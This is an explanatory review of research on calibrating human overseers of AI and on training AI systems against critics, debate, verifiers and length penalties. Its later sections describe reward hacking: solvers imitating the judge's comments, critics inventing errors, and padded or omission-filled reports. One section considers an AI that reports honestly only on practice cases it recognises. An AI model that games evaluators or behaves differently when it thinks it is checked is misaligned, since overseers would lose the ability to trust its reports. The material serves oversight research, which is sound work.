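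Both calibration feedback and statistical correction need many cases. With fifty judgments, a hit rate of 76% has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points.

Outcome feedback takes less work to provide, but studies disagree about how well it improves calibration. *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments* (Kelly and Mandel, 2024) reviews this research. In one study, adding calibration feedback to outcome feedback did not improve calibration further. In others, outcome feedback made overconfident people underconfident, or made them more overconfident because the answers seemed obvious in hindsight.

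### What training has achieved

In the classic experiment, *Training for calibration* (Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1980), people answered 200 two-choice general-knowledge questions in each of 11 sessions and discussed their calibration graphs and scores with the researchers after each session. Their calibration improved considerably, but almost all of the improvement came after the first round of feedback. A second experiment with only three sessions showed the same pattern. One good session may therefore be enough, which would make the training fairly short.

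Stone and Opel tested whether such training also improves discrimination. They showed 84 students slides of artworks and asked for the probability that each work came from the later of two periods. Some students then spent a few minutes reviewing their own calibration graph with an experimenter, who advised them to avoid extreme probabilities where appropriate. Others heard a 30-minute lecture on art history, and a control group did an unrelated task. All the students then judged 100 new slides. The table shows the results before and after training for the harder half of the slides.

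| Group | Overconfidence | Share correct | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration feedback | 18.8 → 10.6 points | 56% → 58% | 0.048 → 0.039 | 0.293 → 0.259 |
| Art history lecture | 17.6 → 18.4 points | 57% → 71% | 0.054 → 0.092 | 0.287 → 0.233 |
| Control | 18.8 → 16.8 points | 58% → 60% | 0.055 → 0.056 | 0.286 → 0.273 |

Feedback reduced students' overconfidence and the lecture helped them tell the periods apart, but neither did both. On the easier slides, the lecture raised accuracy by 7 points but confidence by about 14. Overseers who learn more about a subject may therefore need calibration feedback as well.

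Feedback on discrimination, or how well forecasts separate events that happen from events that don't, doesn't seem to improve it. *The effects of feedback and training on the performance of probability forecasters* (Benson and Önkal, 1992) compared several kinds of feedback over four sessions of 55 forecasts each. According to Stone and Opel, calibration feedback in this study reduced overconfidence about football games, but discrimination feedback improved nothing.

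Weather forecasters, racetrack bettors and experienced bridge players are the usual examples of well-calibrated experts. All three groups get prompt feedback, as Kelly and Mandel point out, but they also deal with the same kind of problem repeatedly. They might become less well calibrated if the amount of information they get changes. Slovic's handicappers lost their calibration as they got more variables, so an overseer who trains on short reports may need separate training on long ones.

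Short courses have also helped people forecast world events. Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Developing expert political judgment*, tested a training module in four years of forecasting tournaments sponsored by the US intelligence community. The module took less than an hour and improved Brier scores by 6 to 11% compared with a control group. It taught people to avoid cognitive biases in general, so the improvement may not have come only from better calibration.

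### How well the gains transfer

Overseers will train on cases that differ from the ones they later judge, so the training is useful only if it transfers. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff found modest improvement on several related tasks and none on two others. *Calibration training for improving probabilistic judgments using an interactive app* reports a more encouraging result from an exploratory study in which 153 business students made 52 forecasts about college football over 11 weeks. Less than 30 minutes of general training modestly reduced their overconfidence, which suggests that the training can carry over to another subject.

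Kelly and Mandel's own study shows how apparent success can mislead. Seventy Canadian intelligence analysts took a three-to-four-hour commercial online course with six rounds of practice questions and feedback. Before and after it, they judged 20 statements about which of two cities was larger and gave ranges for the populations of 20 cities, with 90% confidence that each range contained the true figure. Averaged over both tasks, their overconfidence fell from 21 points to 1.

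That average combines opposite errors. The analysts' ranges had been far too narrow, and the course improved them. But the analysts were already underconfident on the true-or-false statements, and the course made them more so. People who improved more on one task did not tend to improve more on the other. Kelly and Mandel conclude that the course had mainly taught the analysts to be less confident, rather than to judge when they were likely to be right. The study had no control group. The course material also concentrated on overconfidence, so a more balanced course might do better.

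Calibration feedback could make overseers underconfident if their practice cases are harder than their real ones. People are often underconfident on easy cases already, so feedback from hard cases could lead overseers to reject easy cases that deserve approval.

### Considering the opposite, betting and feedback

*Are You Really Sure?* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2024) is the closest study of AI-assisted decisions. Participants saw eight facts about a person, such as age, occupation and weekly working hours, and predicted whether the person earned more than $50,000 a year. They rated their confidence in each prediction from 50 to 100%.

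In one experiment, 241 people made these predictions without AI. A control group made 10 warm-up predictions and 20 that counted, and three other groups did the same with one of the methods in the table.

| Method | What people did | Calibration compared with control | Accuracy compared with control | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Considering the opposite | Before rating their confidence, they named facts that favoured the other answer and the likeliest reason they might be wrong | Better | Better | More complex and mentally demanding |
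| Betting | They bet up to 10 coins on each prediction, with 200 coins worth $1 | No significant difference | Better | No worse experience |
| Calibration feedback | They made 20 extra predictions, saw the answers, and studied a graph of their hit rates | Better | Better | No worse experience, but an extra session |

People also tended to like the process less when they considered the opposite. Feedback added 20 predictions to the 30 that everyone made, but only in a separate session beforehand. An organisation with thousands of cases to review might therefore prefer feedback, while one that makes a few important decisions might accept the extra effort of considering the opposite.

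People were poor judges of their own calibration. The control group was the worst calibrated, but its members rated their confidence as more appropriate than people in the feedback and considering-the-opposite groups rated theirs. So the overseers who most need calibration training may not ask for it.

There are two reasons to be careful with the improvement in calibration. First, Ma and colleagues measured calibration by the average gap between confidence and accuracy at different levels of confidence, which is a noisy measure with only 20 answers per person. Someone who is perfectly calibrated and gives four answers at 75% confidence will on average show a gap of 16 percentage points at that level by chance alone. Second, people in the feedback group saw 20 correct answers, which may have taught them how to predict income. Overconfident people who become more accurate look better calibrated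 even if they are no better at judging their own accuracy. Stone and Opel raise the same concern about a 1977 experiment in which people learned to distinguish European from American handwriting.

### Feedback for people working with an AI

Ma and colleagues tested calibration feedback on 117 people who worked with an AI. Each person made a prediction, saw the AI's prediction and confidence, and then made a final decision. The AI was right 75% of the time, and its confidence was well calibrated.

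People who had received feedback were better calibrated and more accurate than people who hadn't, both before and after they saw the AI's prediction. Their accuracy was 78% before they saw the prediction and didn't rise significantly afterwards. They also rejected correct advice less often, but they accepted wrong advice, the more serious error for an overseer, about as often as people without feedback.

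When people disagreed with the AI, feedback made them more likely to side with whichever of the two was more confident. This reduced errors when the AI's confidence was a good guide to whether it was right, and increased them when the AI was confident and wrong or hesitant and right. Training overseers to compare their confidence with an AI's could therefore make them more likely to accept wrong answers from an overconfident AI.

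More recent research suggests that an AI can influence people's confidence even when they receive feedback. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026) summarises a 2025 experiment by Jingshu Li and colleagues in which people's confidence in their own judgments moved toward the confidence an AI expressed. The effect continued after the AI was gone, and immediate feedback only partly reduced it. Koch also describes a 2026 study in which 246 people solved logic problems. AI help raised their scores by about 3 points, but they overestimated their scores by about 4. An overseer who is well calibrated when working alone may not be when reading an AI's report, so the practice cases should include such reports.

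Considering the opposite could also help overseers notice padding, though Ma and colleagues didn't test this use. An overseer reading the padded safety report could ask, "If this system were unsafe but had passed the trial, how likely would each of the other statements be?" All four would be certain, so the overseer would see that they add no evidence that the system is safe. This method doesn't require cases with known answers. A vaguer question, such as "Why might I be wrong?", might only make the overseer more cautious about every report. Kelly and Mandel note that the evidence for such techniques is mixed.

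### Does a visible track record protect people?

Overseers could also get feedback on the AI's accuracy instead of their own. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* tested this. Students answered 30 questions about subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI that argued for an assigned answer. On the first four, the AI argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. On the fifth, it always disagreed with the student. The table shows how often it persuaded students on that question after being always right or always wrong on the first four.

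| Experiment | Told the correct answer after each discussion? | AI had always been right | AI had always been wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| Second | No | 90% | 89% |
| Third | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| Third | No | 38% | 48% |

When people did not see the correct answers, the AI's record made no significant difference to how much they trusted it. People who saw the answers trusted an unreliable AI much less, though in the first experiment it still persuaded 61% of people after four wrong answers in a row. That experiment used questions people had been unsure about. The third experiment used the question each person had answered correctly with the most confidence, so the AI had to talk them out of a right answer.

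The third experiment also found that a good track record can make people easier to mislead. When people knew the AI had been right four times, it talked 67% of them out of a correct answer, compared with 38% when they didn't know. With around 50 people in each group, a difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance. Knowing an AI's track record therefore makes people more vulnerable to one that is reliable until an important case, even though it protects them from one that keeps making mistakes.

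People who learned that an AI was often wrong still didn't know why. In the first experiment, those with the unreliable AI thought it was about as likely to be making honest mistakes as to be following someone's instructions to mislead them. The researchers had instructed it to mislead them. The distinction matters to an overseer because honest mistakes are more likely to follow a pattern that practice cases reveal.

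In these experiments the AI could lie, and people learned only whether an answer was right. If an AI writes true but padded reports about systems that mostly turn out to be safe, its record may look good even though its evidence is weak.

### A mixture of honest and padded reports

The worked example shows the main limit of calibration feedback. Suppose half of all reports are honest, with independent evidence that justifies 93.8% confidence, and half are padded, with evidence that justifies only 75%. The overseer counts the repeats and feels 93.8% sure after reading either kind. Feedback shows them how often the systems they rated "94%" were really safe:

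hit rate = (93.8% + 75%) / 2 = 84.4%

The overseer learns to state 84.4% confidence in every report and is now perfectly calibrated on average. But they are underconfident about every honest report and overconfident about every padded one, by 9.4 points each. Because 84.4% is below the 90% needed for approval, the overseer now approves no systems, even though about 94 of every 100 with honest reports are safe.

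Feedback removes a calibration error of 0.009, which lowers the Brier score from 0.141 to 0.132. An overseer who could tell honest reports from padded ones would gain another 0.009 in resolution, lowering the score to 0.123. Feedback therefore achieves half of the possible improvement, but it blocks good reports along with bad ones.

The result depends on how common padding is.

| Share of reports that are padded | Hit rate when the overseer feels 94% sure | Decision after feedback |
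|---|---|---|
| 10% | 91.9% | Approve both kinds |
| 20% | 90.1% | Approve both kinds |
| 30% | 88.2% | Approve neither |
| 50% | 84.4% | Approve neither |

No approval threshold can separate padded reports from honest ones, because the overseer gives both the same probability. If no more than about one report in five is padded, the overseer's confidence stays above the threshold after feedback, and the overseer still approves the padded reports. If more are padded, the overseer rejects the honest reports too. Lowering the threshold to 80% would lead the overseer to approve both kinds again.

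### Feedback by type of report

An organisation could instead calculate separate hit rates for honest and padded reports. The overseer would learn that "94%" corresponds to a hit rate of 93.8% for honest reports and 75% for padded ones, and could approve only the honest ones. This requires the true answer for each practice case, and the overseer must also have a label showing whether each report is honest or padded when deciding.

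The labels could come from a critic that looks for repeats, and they need not be perfect. Suppose the critic mislabels a fifth of the padded reports and a fifth of the honest ones. The reports labelled padded would then have a hit rate of 78.8%, and those labelled honest 90.1%, just enough for approval. At a slightly higher error rate, the overseer would have to reject the reports labelled honest as well. Labels based on length would be easier to compute, but many honest reports are long because they contain a lot of evidence.

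Splitting the data also means collecting more of it. An organisation would need about 55 reports of each type to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between hit rates of 93.8% and 75%. It would need at least 150 honest reports to show that their hit rate exceeds 90%, because 93.8% is close to that threshold. These figures cover only one level of confidence. An organisation that wanted separate hit rates for several levels, subjects and overseers would soon run out of cases. It could combine similar groups, but it would risk mixing reports that the overseer should treat differently.

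The overseer might also learn more from seeing why a report was padded than from another hit rate. Reviewing examples where several statements follow from one test would be environmental feedback, which improved discrimination in Stone and Opel's experiment.

### Cases whose truth is never learned

In many kinds of work, overseers find out late or never whether their judgments were correct. An unsafe system may run for months before it causes harm, and an overseer who rejects a system may never learn whether it was safe. Feedback would then cover only approved systems, so it could show that the overseer approves too readily but not that they reject too often.

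Undiscovered failures are a more serious problem because they make the overseer look accurate. With equal numbers of honest and padded reports, 15.6% of the systems the overseer rates "94%" are unsafe. If only half of these failures are discovered, the overseer's hit rate appears to be 92.2% when it is actually 84.4%. The feedback would then seem to support approving both kinds of report.

Even a rational overseer can't always expect good calibration without learning the outcomes. Suppose a hundred systems all depend on the same safety component, which has a 75% chance of working. An overseer who gives each system a 75% chance of being safe has made the best possible judgment, but either all the systems are safe or none are. The hit rate will be 100% or 0%, and neither result means the overseer should have given a different probability. In *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, Kadane and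 Lichtenstein (1982) examined when someone with consistent probabilities should expect to be calibrated, and concluded that efforts to train people to be calibrated "may be misplaced".

An organisation can get some of the missing answers by investigating a random sample of cases much more thoroughly than usual, including some that the overseer rejected. It can also plant known faults in test systems, although overseers may find these easier to spot than real ones. Asking a panel of experts for the answer is cheaper, but if the experts also count the same evidence more than once, the feedback will teach overseers to make the same mistake.

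### An AI that reports differently on practice cases

Calibration feedback depends on practice reports resembling real ones. An AI that could recognise practice cases might write honest reports for those and padded reports for the rest. The overseer would learn that systems rated 94% likely to be safe are safe in 93.8% of practice cases, and would then approve real systems that have only a 75% chance of being safe. The feedback would make the overconfidence worse, because it would give the overseer good evidence for trusting ratings that are accurate only in practice cases. This could also happen by accident if an update changed how the AI writes its reports.

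The AI may easily recognise practice cases, since an organisation tends to reuse cases whose answers it knows. A safer method is to choose real cases at random for full investigation, but only after the AI has submitted its reports, so that it can't tell which ones will be checked. If the overseer had learned from honest practice reports and the real ones were padded, an investigation of fifty systems rated 94% likely to be safe would find about 37 or 38 safe ones instead of 47. That would be a clear warning, but an organisation may not be able to afford fifty full investigations, and one that decides on only a few deployments a year would need a long time to collect fifty cases.

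## Training an AI against critics, opponents and length limits

Calibration feedback can go out of date when an AI starts writing its reports differently. Training can systematically change how the AI writes, because developers often reward a model for winning approval. In *reinforcement learning*, a model produces many answers, an evaluator scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds more common. If a safeguard influences the score, the model also adapts to the safeguard. Testing the safeguard on reports written before training may therefore not predict how well it works afterwards.

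Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, use a standard formula for where this process leads. Training usually includes a penalty for moving too far from the original model. At the optimum,

new share of a kind of report ∝ old share × exp(reward / β)

where β is the strength of that penalty. Suppose 1% of a model's reports are padded, a padded report earns 1 point more than a plain one, and β is 0.2. Relative to plain reports, padded ones become 148 times as common and end up as 60% of the total. If β is 0.1, they end up as more than 99%. The model only has to pad occasionally before training, and the evaluator has to prefer the result.

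### Why training often lengthens answers

Because people rarely score every answer themselves, developers train a *reward model* to predict people's choices between pairs of answers, or they use a language model as the judge. *A Long Way to Go* (2023), by Singhal and colleagues, found on three datasets that this kind of training relied "to a surprising extent" on making responses longer. According to *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on AI-written code, Singhal and colleagues traced the problem to the reward models.

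In 2024, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues showed that training on human approval can also produce answers that are convincing but wrong. After the training, people who checked answers under time pressure approved more wrong ones, and the model was no better at the tasks.

Longer answers are sometimes better. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) describes a 2024 analysis which concluded that AI judges prefer longer answers mainly because they contain more information. But the paper also describes an experiment with trivial problems in which GPT-4 systematically preferred long answers even when they were wrong.

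*Reward hacking* means raising the score without doing the task better. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) still calls exploiting writing style, especially length, its most common form, but reward models no longer all have the same length bias. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested how often five reward models preferred a correct answer to an incorrect one on grade-school mathematics problems. The table shows the results before and after a correction for length bias.

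| Reward model | Correct answer is short | Correct answer is long |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% → 45.8% | 83.7% → 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% → 78.9% | 67.5% → 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% → 84.5% | 71.0% → 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% → 81.9% | 56.2% → 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% → 75.3% | 67.7% → 69.8% |

DeBERTa, an older model, strongly favoured long answers. The other four did better when the correct answer was short, so training on their scores could make a model too brief. The correction narrowed this gap considerably for three of those four, with almost no drawback. It also removed DeBERTa's preference for length, but DeBERTa afterwards chose the correct answer less than half the time. An organisation should check whether its own evaluator favours long or short answers before penalising length.

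Training can make answers longer even when the scoring is perfect. *Beyond Passing Tests* cites evidence that GRPO, a widely used method of reinforcement learning, artificially lengthens responses, especially wrong ones. The method averages the penalty for a wrong answer over its length, so each word of a long wrong answer is penalized less.

### Side effects of length penalties

Lamparth and colleagues trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, with no length penalty, a moderate one and a strong one, repeating each setting four times. As the penalty increased, the average response shrank from 204 to 170 tokens (words or parts of words). Accuracy on a multiple-choice test stayed the same, but accuracy on trivia questions with free-form answers fell from 56% to 41%. The model's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84. The AUC of that confidence, which measures how well it separates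 correct answers from incorrect ones, fell from 0.72 to 0.65.

Training without the penalty had neither effect, which suggests that the penalty caused both. A likely explanation is that hedges take up words, so a model trained to be brief drops them. An overseer would get shorter reports from such a model, but its stated confidence would be a poorer guide to which answers to reject.

Lamparth and colleagues call this *reward bias substitution*. Removing one way to earn undeserved reward makes others relatively more attractive. The formula above shows how this could affect a truthful AI. Suppose that, compared with a plain report, a padded one earns 1 point more and a short one that omits the trial's error rate earns 0.8 points more. A length penalty then cancels the advantage of padding. With β at 0.2, the shares are as follows.

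| Kind of report | Before training | After training, no length penalty | After training, with length penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 98.0% | 32.6% | 63.8% |
| Padded | 1.0% | 49.3% | 0.7% |
| Omits the error rate | 1.0% | 18.1% | 35.5% |

The penalty nearly doubles the share of plain reports, which is an improvement, but it also nearly doubles the share that omit the error rate. Overseers find omissions harder to notice than repetition.

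Correcting the evaluator's scores for length can also cause problems. Lamparth and colleagues retested a published correction on the scores of five reward models. When they pooled answers to many different questions, the correction cut the average strength of the correlation between length and score from 0.32 to 0.04. But among answers to the same question, the four most advanced reward models now favoured shorter answers, and three of them had a stronger length bias than before. On mathematics problems, all five favoured longer answers after the correction. For one reward model, using the corrected scores to pick the best of several answers lowered mathematics accuracy by 3.6 points.

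They also prove that no score computed on a fixed collection of answers can show whether such a correction has worked, even if the evaluator knows the true quality of every answer. The outcome depends on what else the model tends to write, which the collection doesn't show. Developers have to optimise a model against the corrected score and then measure its quality and its other habits. Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published works on such corrections. None reported enough evidence to rule out substitution, and none measured the trained model's confidence.

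The form of the penalty also matters. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one earns nothing, and every 100 words cost 0.2 points. A correct 600-word answer then scores −0.2 and a wrong ten-word answer −0.02, so training favours giving up on problems that need a long answer. Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, multiply instead of subtracting:

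adjusted reward = reward × 1 / (1 + α × length / average length)

The average covers the model's other attempts at the same problem, so hard problems allow longer answers, and α sets how strong the adjustment is. A wrong answer now scores zero, however short it is.

On a hard mathematics competition, the model scored 41.0% after ordinary training. Fixed limits of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens during training lowered the score to 32.5% and 34.8%, whereas the multiplied reward raised it to 44.0% and used about a third fewer tokens than ordinary training. On an easier test, the fixed limits changed the score by less than a point. This supports allowing more length for difficult cases, although the tokens include reasoning that an overseer might never read. Multiplication also gives less protection when the reward is an overseer's approval, because padding still increases the reward if it raises approval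 by a larger proportion than it lowers the length factor. The padded safety report is only 17 words long, so a length penalty would hardly affect it.

### Debate as a training signal

*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reported the first evidence that training models to win debates can make judges more accurate. Its judge could see only the passages that the debaters quoted from the story under discussion. In 2026, two groups studied debates in which no text was hidden from the judge, and asked whether debate also improves the model that gives the answers.

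Wells and colleagues trained a model both to solve mathematics problems and to criticise solutions, with a weaker model as the judge. The solutions became more accurate, but the judge became less reliable. The critic learned to attack every solution in harsh language, and the judge rejected more and more correct ones. In a version with four turns, the critic sometimes agreed with the solution at first and attacked it only in the last turn, when the solver could no longer reply. A fixed turn order can therefore give the last speaker an advantage that models will learn to exploit during training.

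Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, note that the model in that experiment had nearly mastered its problems before training. Their study, at Google DeepMind, used harder problems. A model from the Gemini 2.5 Flash family played both solver and critic, and a smaller, fixed model judged whether the solver's final answer was right. The judge voted eight times. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's was the remainder. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure results. The comparison condition had no critic.

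Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell. It learned to sound authoritative and to insert text that imitated the judge's own comments. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer, and the solver's accuracy levelled off instead of collapsing. Peak accuracy was 72.6% without the critic, 74.7% with it, and 77.3% when the correct answers supplied the reward. The critic thus recovered

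(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 45%

of the possible improvement. The gain of two points matters less than the stability, because a developer without correct answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked. It is also somewhat uncertain. The comparison pools three runs without a critic and four with one, and Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis overstates the certainty by treating repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

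The critic's default instructions were to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often did. By the end it rarely did, because it got more reward for persuading the judge that a solution was wrong. It pointed out steps the solver had skipped, but it also quibbled about the wording of problems. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations and errors. Letting the solver reply partly compensated for the weaker judge.

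In a blog post with the same title as the paper, Brown-Cohen and Kenton explain why they can tolerate this. After training, the developers keep only the solver's first answer and discard the critic, so the critic's honesty matters only if it affects the solver. But if an overseer reads the critic's comments, a critic that has learned to attack every report could make them doubt sound work.

Kenton and colleagues had to limit the length of the critic's comments. In preliminary runs without a limit, the comments grew much longer, the critic won almost every time, and accuracy collapsed. Penalizing comments over 50, 100 or 150 words prevented this, and peak accuracy was similar at all three limits. The researchers point out that the limit may also keep the critic from explaining subtle errors.

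### Does the opponent need training too?

*Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* (Arcadia Alignment, 2026) imitated training with less computation. For each of 28 problems in programming, logic puzzles and formal mathematics, the researchers generated 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each solution. They then calculated what would happen if the solver submitted whichever of several solutions the judge rated highest and the critic chose its critiques in a similar way.

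On the programming problems, selecting solutions for a judge who had no critic's help raised the solver's win rate but lowered its accuracy. Adding a critic reversed the fall in accuracy. Choosing stronger critiques made no clear difference beyond that, which suggests that an ordinary critic may be enough. The benefit on programming and puzzles remained when the researchers gave a lone solver as much extra text for reasoning as the debate used. On formal mathematics, the lone solver did better with the extra reasoning, and letting the solver in a debate reply to the critic lowered accuracy.

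Kenton and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about the critic. In their preliminary runs, a critic that didn't learn alongside the solver did no better than having no critic. The amount of optimization pressure may explain the difference. Picking the best of ten or twenty solutions can't teach a solver habits that work across many problems, whereas a long training run gives it time to learn what a fixed critic misses. If so, a critic that performs well in a short test could still fail during training.

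### Training against a verifier

In 2024, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to write solutions that a smaller model could check. The smaller model, called the *verifier*, learned to predict whether a solution to a grade-school math problem was correct. A helpful *prover* earned rewards when the verifier accepted its correct solutions, and a "sneaky" prover earned rewards when the verifier accepted its incorrect ones. The researchers then retrained the verifier on the new solutions and repeated the cycle.

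The gains from training for one verifier partly carried over to people. As training progressed, people with limited time became more accurate at checking the helpful prover's solutions but less accurate at checking the sneaky one's. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* adds that this method rewards reasoning that is easy to follow rather than conclusions that are true.

Retraining on known answers is the feature most relevant to padding. In the worked example, a verifier trained on enough padded reports and their outcomes would learn that only 75% of the systems were safe. It would then score a padded report no higher than a plain one, which would remove the incentive to pad. But this requires reliable answers, which overseers often lack.

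It may also be easier to train a critic to identify correct solutions than to train it to convince a judge of them. In a separate experiment, Kenton and colleagues rewarded a critic for classifying solutions correctly, and it learned to do so reasonably well. When they instead rewarded it for leading the fixed judge to the correct verdict, it improved only slowly. They suspect that the judge's verdicts were too inconsistent to learn from, or too hard to change.

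### How safeguards may interact

Researchers have tested only a few combinations in training, mostly on mathematics and with AI judges. The table lists the combinations discussed here and two that none of these experiments tested.

| Combination | Tested in training? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Word limit on an opponent | Yes | The opponent stopped overwhelming the judge |
| Numbered steps with a length limit on each, and no opponent | Yes | The solver's accuracy peaked lower and fell faster |
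| Extra reply from the solver, with a weaker judge | Yes | The judge's reliability lasted longer |
| Length limit on a report, with a critic that flags repeats | No | Unknown |
| Calibration feedback for an overseer whose approval trains the AI | No | Unknown |

In Kenton and colleagues' experiments, limiting the critic helped but limiting the solver's steps hurt, so the same cap may not suit every participant. They say the solver did worse because keeping to the format distracted it from the mathematics.

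A length limit should make a critic's task easier. In the padded safety report, the overseer stays below 90% confidence if the critic misses no more than two repeats. The more items a report is allowed to contain, the larger the share of repeats the critic has to catch.

| Maximum number of items | Possible repeats | Repeats the critic must catch |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | None |
| 5 | 4 | 2 (50%) |
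| 8 | 7 | 5 (71%) |
| 22 | 21 | 19 (90%) |

Training could undo much of this protection. Suppose a critic catches 95% of plainly worded repeats but only 40% of reworded ones. If one repeat in ten is reworded before training, the critic catches about 90% overall. Under a five-item limit, a padded report then wins approval only 0.4% of the time, assuming the critic catches or misses each repeat independently. If the AI learns to reword every repeat, that figure rises to 48%. The critic is as good as before at catching each kind of repeat, but the AI no longer writes the mix that gave the 90% rate. Developers would have to measure the rate again on reports from the trained model and probably retrain the critic.

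An opponent's own length limit must leave it enough room to make its case, especially when it has to show that two tests relied on the same faulty data. Results on mathematics problems were similar at 50 and 150 words, but one error can settle a mathematics problem, so those results don't show that 50 words are enough to explain a flaw shared by two tests.

Training might also help an opponent that has room for only one point. At first, the opponent's best move is to point out the AI's repetition. If the AI then stopped padding, the opponent's best move would be to supply a contrary finding that the AI had omitted. Training could thus correct the padding first and then the omission, provided that the opponent knows about the finding and the AI doesn't return to padding once the opponent stops pointing it out.

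Calibration feedback faces two difficulties when the AI learns from the overseer's approval. The first is delay. If the share of padded reports rises from 10% to 50%, the share of systems that are safe when the overseer feels "94% sure" falls from 91.9% to 84.4%. In a sample of fifty such cases, about 42 systems would be safe instead of 46, a difference that chance could easily produce. The AI might change again before the organisation had enough cases to be sure that the hit rate had fallen.

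The other difficulty is that feedback may not remove the reward for padding. Suppose the overseer's corrected confidence is the reward, and a plain report of one passed trial earns a justified 75%. If a share s of the reports that look 94% convincing are padded, the overseer learns to give all of them 93.8% − 18.8s, in percentage points. The advantage of padding over a plain report is then

(93.8 − 18.8s) − 75 = 18.8 × (1 − s) points

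When half of these reports are padded, padded reports still earn 9.4 points more than honest ones. The advantage disappears only when all the reports are padded. Separate hit rates for honest and padded reports would remove the advantage sooner, but training rewards the AI for making the two kinds harder to tell apart.
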